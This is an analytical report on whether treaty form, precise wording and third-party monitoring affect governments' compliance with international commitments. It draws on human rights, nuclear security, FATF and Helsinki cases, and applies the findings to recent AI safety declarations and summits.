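If a government fears for its reputation at home, voters' reactions matter more than whether a promise is legally binding. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) tested this in survey experiments on the Paris Agreement with national samples of Americans. Reading that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its climate record increased respondents' support for complying with the agreement.

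Criticism worked best when the country had partly kept its promise, and less well when it had kept it fully or not at all. Governments could reduce the effect by answering the criticism. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans, and criticism from allies did not work significantly better than criticism from other countries.

National targets under the Paris Agreement are not binding, so the experiments suggest that a government can suffer politically for missing a target that no court could enforce. But the experiments measured opinions rather than policy, and they tested the effect of foreign criticism rather than legal form. A direct test would tell half the respondents that a broken promise was made in a treaty and the other half that the same promise was made in a declaration. Breaking an AI declaration may also do a government less political harm than missing a climate target,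 because few voters have heard of AI declarations.

### Why treaties and declarations are hard to compare

Governments decide whether a promise will be legally binding at the same time as they decide what to promise, so compliance rates can make legal form look more or less effective than it is. If governments put only promises they expect to keep into treaties, compliance will be high even if the legal form has no effect. If they save treaties for problems where everyone is tempted to cheat, compliance may look poor even though the legal form is helping. Both probably happen, and it's unclear which is more common.

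An ideal study would compare two promises with the same content, made by the same states at the same time, only one of them legally binding. Governments have little reason to make such a pair. In 2015, after two decades of serious attempts to find out whether legal force matters, Bodansky called the question "next to impossible" to answer empirically.

The closest available test is to compare a promise before and after it becomes legally binding, while its content stays roughly the same. In 1998, for instance, governments turned a voluntary system for warning countries about imports of hazardous chemicals and pesticides into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. But they did so partly because the voluntary system had worked well enough to build on, so any later success could be due to the treaty's legal force or to the strengths the system already had.

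Legal obligation alone therefore predicts little about whether governments will keep a promise. The strongest evidence for it is a temporary effect in a field where investors were watching, and some of that effect may have come from the public promise rather than the law. It can't predict which of the existing AI declarations governments will keep, because all of them have the same low grade of legal obligation.

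## Does precise wording change what governments do?

The AI declarations all score low on obligation, but some are more precise than others, which might help predict which promises governments keep. The effect of precision is as hard to test as that of legal form, because governments tend to use vague words for promises they expect to find difficult.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a text that largely avoids this problem. The Paris Principles of 1991, which are unrelated to the Paris AI texts or the Paris climate treaty, set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, a public body that investigates abuses and advises on laws. The Principles are not binding, and governments had almost no chance to water them down.

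### An accident of drafting

About 50 people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in October 1991. Most came from human rights bodies, campaign groups and UN agencies, and few represented governments. They spent the first two days describing how their institutions worked. On the last day they adopted, without debate, a draft that representatives of four national institutions had written privately. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged and without a vote in December 1993.

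Haste and ignorance shaped much of the wording. For example, few human rights ombudsmen from Latin America attended, so the text described the powers typical of their offices weakly or left them out. Someone close to the talks recalled that the drafters did not know Spain's human rights ombudsman existed. In a normal negotiation, diplomats would have had years to weaken the clauses that might burden their governments most.

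Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that help such an institution to be independent or effective, and recorded which of them 107 countries had adopted. They sorted the safeguards by how the Principles dealt with them:

- Eight had firm wording, which is precise, unconditional and not optional, and usually includes "shall". One was that a constitution or law should establish the institution.
- Nine had flexible wording, which is vague, optional or hedged, and usually includes "may". One was the power to hear complaints from individuals.
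- The Principles omitted five, including protection for the institution's leaders against dismissal without cause.

The comparison supports a causal claim only if the firmly worded safeguards were no easier to adopt, and they don't seem to have been. Institutions that already existed in 1991 had 63% of the safeguards that would later get firm wording and 64% of those that would get flexible wording. On a five-point scale of difficulty, 36 experts rated the firm safeguards 2.54 on average and the flexible ones 2.53. The experts considered the firm safeguards somewhat more important, but they answered in 2013, when the Principles may already have influenced their opinions. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the main result.

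### What firm wording achieved

Among countries that created an institution after the meeting, a safeguard had a 55% chance of adoption if the Principles omitted it and a 74% chance if the Principles worded it firmly. Flexible wording made no measurable difference compared with omission. Firm wording had a larger effect in authoritarian states, where the chance rose from 42% to 81%, than in democracies, where it rose from 60% to 73%.

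Flexible clauses had no effect, though Abbott and colleagues' treatment of precision as a matter of degree might have led one to expect a smaller effect than that of firm clauses. Linos and Pegram explain this by what critics can prove. A government that wants credit for meeting a standard, but finds it burdensome, will work on the clauses where failure is easiest to see. Campaigners can point to the gap if it ignores a "shall", but it can still claim to have followed the text if it ignores a "may".

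Chile did this when it created its institution in 2009. Its president promised strict adherence to the Principles, and the new body got firmly worded safeguards that were rare in Latin America, such as seats for civil society. It did not get the power to hear individual complaints, although similar bodies in the region normally had that power. A government minister defended the omission by pointing out that the Principles did not require it.

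Linos and Pegram also compared institutions from before and after the meeting to see whether governments had moved effort away from the flexibly worded safeguards.

| Chance that an institution had a safeguard | Created before the meeting | Created after |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm wording | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, flexible wording | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states, firm wording | 65% | 81% |
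| Authoritarian states, flexible wording | 64% | 44% |

These figures imply that institutions in authoritarian states gained an average of about 1.3 of the eight firm safeguards and lost about 1.8 of the nine flexible ones. The typical authoritarian institution may therefore have ended up with fewer safeguards overall.

This result is less certain than the main one. It compares different countries, only 30 of them authoritarian, and later authoritarian governments may have wanted weaker institutions. Safeguards that the Principles omitted also became rarer in these states, though that decline was not statistically significant. Flexible wording may therefore have done no harm itself, but protected a safeguard no more than omitting it would have.

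The study measured how institutions were designed on paper, but a government can give a body strong powers and then underfund it. "Firm" also combines precision and the strength of the verb, which the scoring of AI declarations treats separately. An article by Linos and Pegram for the political science website Good Authority uses the clause that an institution "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible as an example of firm wording. That clause is mandatory but not very precise. The study is therefore better evidence for removing wording that lets governments avoid a promise than for making the promise more detailed.

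A network of human rights institutions also checked its members' safeguards and gave an "A" grade to those that had all the firmly worded ones. The grade brought little more than status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but Linos and Pegram suspect it helped the safeguards spread. Firm wording might achieve less without such grading.

If AI promises work like the ones Linos and Pegram studied, signatories of the Paris Call should pay more attention to its shutdown clause than to its clause on outside evaluation "where appropriate". A developer could cite its shutdown mechanism as proof that it takes the whole text seriously. But the study covered only governments, and developers are companies.

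### Scores for G7 and G20 promises

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded how well G7 members keep selected summit promises. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* reports that a sister group has done the same for the G20 since 2008, together with RANEPA, a Russian state academy. The Toronto graders are scholars, students and other volunteers. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance.

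The G7 Research Group turns the average score into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. In 2024, for example, G7 leaders promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gave seven members, including the European Union, +1 and France 0. The average is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, and (0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 gives 94%. This conversion makes the percentages look generous. If every member had started work and none had finished, each would have got 0 and the result would be 50%.

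Two other AI promises got perfect scores, one in the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) and one in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024).

| Summit | Promise on AI | Members with full marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance work on AI | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| G20, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 20 of 20 | 100% |
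| G7, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI promotes equal opportunities at work | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The first two promises would have been hard to break. A government promoted further discussions just by taking part in international meetings on AI, which every G20 member had its own reasons to do in 2023. These promises are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. By contrast, a 2025 G7 promise to establish standards-based markets for critical minerals had scored only 25% by that December, according to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit at Évian.

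*G7 France* reports that compliance with G7 promises on AI and other digital technology averaged 74% across all years, close to the 78% average for all subjects. The 74% figure covers only 22 promises, while Nancy Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology promises from the 2025 summit alone, about two-thirds of them on AI.

The graders choose which promises to assess and take only those they can measure, so the vaguest never get a score. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which sets the Toronto groups' rules, also excludes most sentences in which leaders "note" something, "recognize the importance" of it or "reaffirm the need for" it. Under these rules, the strongest clause of the New Delhi declaration and the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons would probably not count as promises.

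The manual compares promises with strong and weak verbs. John Kirton, who leads the Toronto research, classed a promise as ambitious if its verb meant doing more than before, such as "adopt" or "implement", and as unambitious if it meant doing no more, such as "continue" or "reaffirm". Among 21 promises from the 1996 G7 summit, the ambitious ones averaged 78% and the others 60%. For 20 promises from 2025, the manual gives 78% and 35%, but Kirton had halved the score behind the 35% as a penalty for low ambition. Without that penalty, the score is about 70% and the gap is about 8 points, on a very small sample.

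Dates, numbers and named bodies are closer to what precision normally means. *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* and *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, both by Caroline Bracht and Hanh Nguyen (2018), test whether promises with these features score higher.

| Feature of the promise | G7 and G8 scores | G20 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | No clear link | No clear link |
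| Deadline within a year | Not estimated | No clear link |
| Deadline more than a year away | Slightly higher in one model, no clear link in another | Lower |
| Names the main international organisation for the subject | Mixed | Mixed |
| Names an agent to help carry it out | Mixed | Lower, unless there is also a long deadline |

The G20 estimates rest on only 59 observations, so the odd results for deadlines and agents may be noise. A simpler count in *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) is no more informative. Compliance averaged +0.37 (about 69%) for promises with a deadline and +0.21 (about 61%) for those with a numerical target, but the researchers had assessed only two of the 42 promises with a target.

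A precise promise could change more behaviour than a vague one and still get a lower score, so low scores don't show that targets and deadlines fail. Leaders may attach numbers to their more demanding promises. The grading also favours vague promises, because almost any activity can count as "promoting" something, while a government that promised a 30% cut and achieved 20% has missed its target.

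### The Nuclear Security Summits

From 2010 to 2016, leaders held four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. At the first, in Washington, all 47 countries endorsed a general communiqué and a work plan. Thirty countries also made their own specific pledges, more than 60 in all, which became known as "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium, a material used in nuclear weapons, by the end of 2010 and the rest by the next summit in 2012.

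A year after the Washington summit, governments had completed roughly 60% of the pledges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) puts the figure at about 80% by February 2012. A later report (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) puts it above 90% by the Seoul summit in March 2012. Some of the difference may come from work that governments finished or announced just before they met.

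Nobody has a comparable figure for the communiqué. Cann, Davenport and Balza did not track it, because it set no measurable goals for individual countries and hedged many promises with phrases such as "as appropriate". It is therefore unclear from the summits whether governments kept precise promises more often than vague ones, but outsiders could check only the precise ones. The Paris Call's clause on outside evaluation is hedged in much the same way and would be equally hard to track.

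The completion rates also overstate what the pledges achieved. The hosts had invited countries to list actions they had "recently completed". Chile had removed its last 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the summit opened, and Britain had ratified a treaty on nuclear terrorism seven months before the summit, yet both counted as kept pledges. The United States and Russia had promised to sign an agreement on disposing of plutonium, and they signed it at the summit.

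Ukraine is a better example of influence. It removed all its highly enriched uranium by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The United States had offered technical and financial help that it expected to cost more than $60 million, so the wording of the pledge was not the only cause. But the quantities and dates made clear what Ukraine had to deliver in return. Specific promises can still be broken, though. Belarus also said it would give up all its highly enriched uranium before the 2012 summit, then broke its promise.

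By the last nuclear security summit, 53 countries had made more than 935 commitments, according to *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018). Its main sources were governments' reports on their own progress, which had no standard format because states had rejected a common template. Laura Holgate, who had led American preparations for the summits, writes in the same volume that momentum slowed after the last one and that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

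### The case against precision

One objection to precise wording is that it can show a reluctant government how little it has to do. The evidence from authoritarian states supports this, since their institutions gained the safeguards that the Principles worded firmly but had fewer of those on which the text was flexible or silent. However, the problem could be that the Principles were firm on only some of the important safeguards. Drafters who want to avoid loopholes should therefore be careful about mixing firm and flexible clauses in the way the Paris Call does.

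Precise rules also become outdated, and they preserve their drafters' mistakes. Experts rated protection against dismissal without cause as one of the most important safeguards, but the 1991 drafters ran out of time to discuss it. Eighteen years later, Chile was still designing its institution around their text. This is a serious concern for AI, where a list of models or tests could be out of date within a year. Leaders at the nuclear summits dealt with this problem by making short-lived pledges, mostly for single tasks, and bringing new ones every two years. A promise to complete one round of tests by a set date would age better than a permanent testing standard.

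Firm wording may drive a few countries away. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries where they would have expected an active human rights institution but found none. Civil war, dictatorship or isolation was enough to explain most of these cases, and looser wording would not have helped. They found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner under a more flexible text. These are only three countries, but China is one of the two that matter most for an AI agreement.

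The nuclear summits offered a way round this, because every country could endorse the vague communiqué and then choose its own precise pledges. Countries were more reluctant to sign joint pledges, called "gift baskets". Each attracted between three and 35 signatories, and by March 2016 China and India had not signed any.

The most damaging objection is that governments will make a promise precise only after they have made it easy. Letting countries write their own pledges invites this, as Chile and Britain showed. Linos and Pegram's study of the Paris Principles can't answer the objection, because it is credible only to the extent that governments did not bargain over the wording. Linos and Pegram argue that a firm clause should work at least as well when governments negotiate it themselves, because they would see it as more legitimate. They may be right about how governments treat a clause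 once it exists, but in an ordinary negotiation the firm clause might never be written, or it might cover something trivial. The study's results suggest that removing "where appropriate" from the Paris Call would have strengthened its promise of outside evaluation, but they can't show whether the developers would still have signed or what they would have asked for in return.

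## Does giving a third party a role change what governments do?

Firm wording may have worked for human rights institutions partly because a network was grading them. Grading is one of several jobs an outside body can do, from hosting a meeting to issuing a binding judgment.

### Six roles, from weakest to strongest

| Role | How it could change behaviour | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts talks | Officials want something to report before their minister faces the others | Nuclear Security Summits | Low |
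| Collects self-reports | Officials have to find out what their own government has done | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Moderate |
| Organises peer review | Experts from other states ask about the gaps, and a poor report embarrasses the officials responsible | Financial Action Task Force evaluations | Moderate |
| Inspects independently | Cheats risk discovery, and honest states have less reason to suspect each other | International Atomic Energy Agency | Moderate |
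| Lists offenders publicly | Investors, voters and other governments can act on the list | Financial Action Task Force grey list | Moderate |
| Makes binding decisions | A government that loses must comply or openly defy a ruling | European Court of Human Rights | High |

The order is rough because a public list can hurt a country more than an inspection whose findings stay private, although a body usually needs to conduct some review before it can draw up a credible list. Four of the six roles also share the moderate grade, so the grade doesn't distinguish an office that files reports from a body that can alarm a country's banks.

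### How often states delegate

Even in treaties, states often give outsiders no role. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most commonly dispute settlement. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos, 2012) counts how many agreements, in a random sample of 234 from the United Nations' treaty register, provide for punishing a state that breaks the rules.

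| Field | Agreements in the sample | With punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
| All | 234 | 33% |

Only six of the 234 agreements offered help to states that struggled to comply, and one offered a reward. Monitoring is more common. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) finds it in 60% of the sample, including 89% of disarmament agreements but none of the monetary ones. Monitoring can consist only of states reporting on themselves. About 63% of human rights agreements assign monitoring to an existing international organisation, compared with 10% of economic agreements.

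The figure for punishment in human rights agreements looks high, given how rarely anyone punishes a government for torture. Koremenos counts an agreement as providing for punishment if it lets states complain to the UN Security Council, as the Genocide Convention does, even though the Council may well do nothing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has no punishment clause, but Koremenos argues that its members understood that violators could face punishment and left the clause out on purpose.

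States also delegate more to third parties when they have strong reasons to cheat, when they are uncertain about each other, and when the parties to the agreement are numerous and diverse. Third parties therefore tend to get the hard cases, so a simple comparison of treaties with and without them will probably understate their usefulness.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The best-known case of a third party giving force to a non-binding text is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 created it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits, and it also took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes a secretariat of 65 people in Paris, 39 voluntary members, and nine regional bodies that extend the system to more than 200 economies.

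On the scale used here, FATF's 40 recommendations are low on obligation because they are not legally binding. They are fairly high on precision; banks, for instance, should find out who ultimately owns an account and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are moderate on delegation because the members review one another through a joint body.

About once a decade, a team of experts assesses each country using a handbook of nearly 200 pages. The team first reviews the country's laws, then visits to see how they work. The country can dispute the draft report before FATF's members discuss it in full session and publish it. If the report finds serious gaps and the country makes too little progress on them, FATF puts the country on a public list, which it updates three times a year.

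Most listed countries are on the grey list, which is for countries that have promised reforms and accepted closer monitoring. It had 23 countries in September 2022. The black list is for the worst cases, and FATF has called on its members to take countermeasures against two countries on it, Iran and North Korea.

Julia Morse, whose book Zerden was reviewing, argues that banks avoid countries on the grey list even though FATF does not tell them to. She calls this "unofficial market enforcement". Foreign banks examine payments from a listed country more closely, so transfers take longer and cost more. Local banks and businesses then press their government to pass the missing laws. Morse traces this process in Thailand and the Philippines.

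Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws that made terrorist financing a crime. In quarterly data from 2010 to 2015, listing was also associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending. That would be a severe penalty, since the median fall in the same measure during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was about 10%.

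### Did the banks really react?

The estimate for bank lending has not held up well. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets enforce the lists at all. When they reran Morse's analysis, they noticed that gaps in the economic data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no drop in foreign direct investment, incoming portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

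Their explanation is that FATF's lists give banks very little usable information. Banks have to consult dozens of other lists, many of which conflict, and they can buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies. A bank with a detailed profile of an importer in Manila has less need for a general warning about the Philippines.

Other evidence is mixed. Records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, show that a country receives up to 10% fewer payments after it joins the grey list, but sends as many as before. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that listing was associated with economic harm mainly between 2008 and 2015, and with some improvements later. From 2016 FATF added only countries that had agreed to a plan of action, so investors may have begun to see a listing as a sign of reform. Listing probably does a country some economic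 harm, but much less than losing 14% of its bank lending would.

None of this refutes Morse's finding about laws. A finance minister who believes that a listing will scare off foreign banks has a reason to act even if the belief is wrong. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the threat of the blacklist had concentrated minds like a gun to the head. Case-Ruchala and Nance think this fear explains much of why governments commit to FATF's rules. If they are right, FATF's influence depends on a reputation that could fade as governments learn how little harm a listing does.

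The effect on laws may also partly reflect selection. FATF lists countries with serious gaps, which have the most left to fix, and some of them would have fixed the gaps after a poor review even without a list. The review, the technical advice and the threat arrive together, so it's hard to tell how much the list added.

### Laws on paper

Passing a law is easier than getting banks to follow it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's rule that money laundering must be a crime. Yet leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that routinely broke the rules. When researchers posed as suspicious customers in field experiments, many banks failed to screen them, and banks in wealthy countries were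 among the worst.

The countries that wrote the recommendations and dominate FATF are rich, so their banks' poor results can't come from a lack of money or expertise. Screening costs a bank money and can drive away customers. A government can pass a law in a few months and get credit for it at the next review. Making thousands of bank clerks follow the law takes years, and reviewers see little of what the clerks do.

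It is also unclear whether the system has reduced crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. They add that these figures exclude any criminals whom the rules deterred or forced into more expensive methods. Zerden points out that Morse's book does not test whether illicit finance fell. FATF has recognised the gap between law and practice, and its reviews now grade countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

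FATF is therefore good evidence that a third party can get non-binding rules into national law, but not that those laws achieve their purpose. The rules have also hurt poorer countries, where some banks have dropped whole groups of clients to avoid having to check them.

### Helsinki and its follow-up meetings

The Helsinki Final Act gave no outside body authority over its signatories. In 1975 the Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and in return it accepted passages on human rights, contact between divided families and access to information. The 35 signatories also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they were carrying out the text. That meeting was only a forum for talks, the weakest role in the table.

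Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act, and some readers took its commitments seriously. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of abuses and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In 1976 the US Congress also set up a commission to monitor what the signatories did, and the commission circulated the groups' reports in the West.

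No state had authorised the Moscow group, so its work does not count as delegation in Bradley and Kelley's sense. But the Belgrade meeting gave the group a deadline and an audience. If a report reached a Western embassy in time, an ambassador could use it in a speech that Soviet diplomats had to hear.

For about ten years this helped the dissidents little. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, raised individual cases at Belgrade, but the closing document did not mention human rights. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov before the meeting began and later sent him to a labour camp for seven years. By September 1982 the police had jailed or exiled so many members that the Moscow group disbanded. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose to about 51,000 people in 1979 and then fell below 1,000 in 1984. The text had not changed, but relations with the United States had collapsed.

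The Soviet Union changed course only under Mikhail Gorbachev. It began releasing many political prisoners in 1987. In January 1989, at the end of a follow-up meeting in Vienna, it accepted much more detailed promises and a procedure that let one state demand answers from another about particular cases. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act contributed to the end of Communist rule, because it gave opposition movements a common cause and kept human rights on the diplomatic agenda. But a failing economy, the cost of the arms race and Gorbachev's own convictions might have produced the reforms anyway.

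The Soviet Union had also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that covers many of the same rights and has a committee of experts to examine states' reports. The Moscow dissidents nevertheless organised around the Final Act. The prospect of Western governments attending the Belgrade meeting probably mattered more to them than legal force or an expert committee. The contrast isn't perfect, since Charter 77, the Czechoslovak movement, appealed to both texts.

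The follow-up meetings contributed a good deal to the rise of the monitoring groups, which used the text's name and timed their reports for the meetings. The meetings did almost nothing to protect anyone before 1986. They probably contributed something to what happened after that, but it's hard to say how much.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Both cases are famous partly because something happened, so they may give too favourable a picture. The widest check on them is the meta-analysis by Hoffman and colleagues. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes searching 24,096 records and finding 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier puts the number of treaties at 53.

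The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade, so the team put every result on one scale by converting it into a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. But a large study of a small effect can get the same z-statistic as a small study of a large effect.

Outside trade and finance, the results were poor. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise what happened when the team compared four kinds of mechanism in those five weaker fields:

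| Mechanism | Associated with better results? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | Yes |
| Complaints | No |
| Oversight | No |
| Transparency | No |

The team defines enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

This counts against the roles with a moderate grade, which are mostly oversight and transparency, though less than it seems to. If states appoint monitors mainly for problems where they expect cheating, as Koremenos's work implies, then monitored treaties face harder problems from the start. The categories are also broad. "Oversight" could include both a committee that reads late reports and inspectors who visit a chemical plant, and you can't learn much about the inspectors from an average across the two.

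FATF doesn't fit the categories either. It has no court and usually relies on publicity, but governments fear a specific financial consequence. It also works in finance, where agreements tend to succeed whatever their design. A public list of countries that fail to test their AI models might therefore have much less effect than FATF's list, which bankers read.

The timing of the effects is more encouraging for declarations. The pooled studies found the largest effects at signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations themselves change what governments regard as normal, while officials are in constant contact and the press is watching. Declarations are also negotiated and signed, so they could have much of the same effect. But von Stein's work on the IMF rule suggests instead that governments reform first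 and sign when they are ready. Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because large ones have to weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

### Is the third party only an instrument?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that third parties matter. They could argue that FATF's lists matter because the United States, Britain and the European Union control most of the world's finance, and that Belgrade mattered because Washington chose to make an issue of it. Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave in after FATF listed it, but it also faced an American embargo.

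The sceptic is right that a third party needs power behind it to change what governments do. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years, partly because sanctions had already cut them off from most of the banks that might have punished them. No great power or market reliably backs the United Nations human rights committees, and governments have found the committees easy to ignore.

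FATF is not simply an American tool. Morse counted at least 18 official US allies on its grey list, and according to Zerden, American officials can intervene only on narrow technical points and have to build coalitions like everyone else. The United States gains from this arrangement because it can get other countries to reform without facing the political consequences of imposing sanctions itself.

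In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list of countries with weak controls, without relying on the third party. The list included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the member governments rejected it unanimously within weeks. The Commission represented one of the world's largest markets, but it lacked a review process that the listed countries and its own members accepted. Lobbying by Washington and Riyadh also played a part, so the case does not isolate the effect of legitimacy.

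Power can sometimes change a government's conduct without any third party, as the threat of American sanctions may have done for the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. It is much harder to find a third party that changed a reluctant government's conduct without power or money behind it. A third party provides a judgment about who has failed to keep a commitment, and other governments can support that judgment without seeming to do a rival's bidding. The judgment is useful only if somebody is ready to act on it.

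### The roles that AI declarations use

Most of the AI declarations give third parties either no role or the weakest one, hosting talks. The G7's Hiroshima texts go one step further and add self-reporting, but by companies rather than governments. The scientific panel that came out of the Bletchley summit reviews the technology, not what governments do about it.

No AI declaration sets up peer review of governments, independent inspection, a public list of laggards or a body with the power to decide. Peer review would be the smallest step beyond this, and FATF relied on it for 11 years before publishing its first list in 2000. But FATF's reviewers had 40 recommendations to work from. A team visiting a signatory of the Paris statement would have to judge whether the country's AI was "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the government could easily dispute its findings.

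## Did governments do what the AI declarations said?

Nobody has the job of checking whether governments keep the promises in AI declarations, so an outsider has to compare the texts with what happened afterwards. Most of the sentences are too vague to check, but the table lists nine promises from 2023 and 2024 that are specific enough. Two come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. The last column is a judgement about what governments would have done without the texts.

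| Promise | Wording | Due | What happened | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: hold another summit | "Look forward to meeting again" | 2024 | Kept, May 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Bletchley: scientific report on frontier AI | Agree to support | Before the French summit of February 2025 (date set in Seoul) | Kept, January 2025 | Probably, with fewer countries |
| Bletchley: government testing of new models | Commit, "depending on their circumstances" | None | Kept by some countries | Probably |
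| Bletchley: return to more ambitious safety policies | Agree | Seoul and French summits | Partly kept in Seoul, not in Paris | Unclear |
| Seoul leaders: network of safety institutes | "Shared ambition" | None | Kept, November 2024 | Possibly, in a looser form |
| Seoul ministers: guidelines for safety testing | Plan to collaborate | None | Kept, July 2026 | Unclear |
| Seoul ministers: proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Plan, "with the ambition" | Before the French summit | Missed | Did not happen |
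| Global Digital Compact: UN scientific panel | Commit | None | Kept, August 2025 | Unlikely |
| Global Digital Compact: UN dialogue on governing AI | Commit | None | Kept, July 2026 | Unlikely |

Governments kept seven of the nine promises, but they would probably have done three of those seven things without any declaration.

### The scientific report

Britain's science ministry commissioned the scientific report that governments agreed at Bletchley to support, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version shortly before the Seoul summit. The full report appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the French summit opened.

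The team issued two shorter updates in late 2025, including the *Second key update* (2025), which the Australian government republished. A second edition of the report, with contributions from more than 100 experts, followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

Britain would probably have produced something like the International AI Safety Report on its own. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed the report in a speech six days before the Bletchley summit, and the British safety institute provides its secretariat. The other governments added legitimacy. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China was among them, and a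 purely British report might not have had a Chinese nominee.

Supporting the *International AI Safety Report 2026* commits a government to very little. According to the report, the panel gives only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Even so, the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second after commenting on drafts of it.

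### Which safety institutes came before the declarations?

In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes. This was accurate, because most of the efforts had begun months earlier. The table covers the nine signatories that later joined the network of institutes. Germany and Italy also signed but are not members in their own right.

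| Signatory | Announced its institute | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 October 2023 | Six days before Bletchley |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | First day of Bletchley |
| Japan | December 2023 | Between summits |
| European Union (AI Office) | January 2024 | Between summits |
| Canada | April 2024 | Between summits |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | First day of Seoul |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | Second day of Seoul |
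| France | 31 January 2025 | Ten days before Paris |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Between summits |

Britain announced its AI safety institute before anyone signed the Bletchley Declaration, and built it from a taskforce that had been working since the summer of 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on the day governments issued the declaration, so officials must have planned it earlier. The text of the declaration therefore can't have caused either decision. By the time leaders signed in Seoul, five of the nine had already announced an institute.

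The summits may have mattered more than the declarations. Five of the nine institutes were announced within ten days of a summit, although such days made up less than a tenth of the period between the British and Australian announcements. Ministers about to host or attend a summit want something to announce. The summits therefore probably affected when governments created their institutes, and perhaps whether some governments created one at all.

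Australia is the government most likely to have been influenced by a declaration. It signed in Seoul and joined the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but announced its own institute only a year later, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Being a member without an institute was presumably awkward. But by then Australia also had many foreign examples to copy, and AI had become much more capable, so its promise was only one of several reasons to act.

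### New names and present powers

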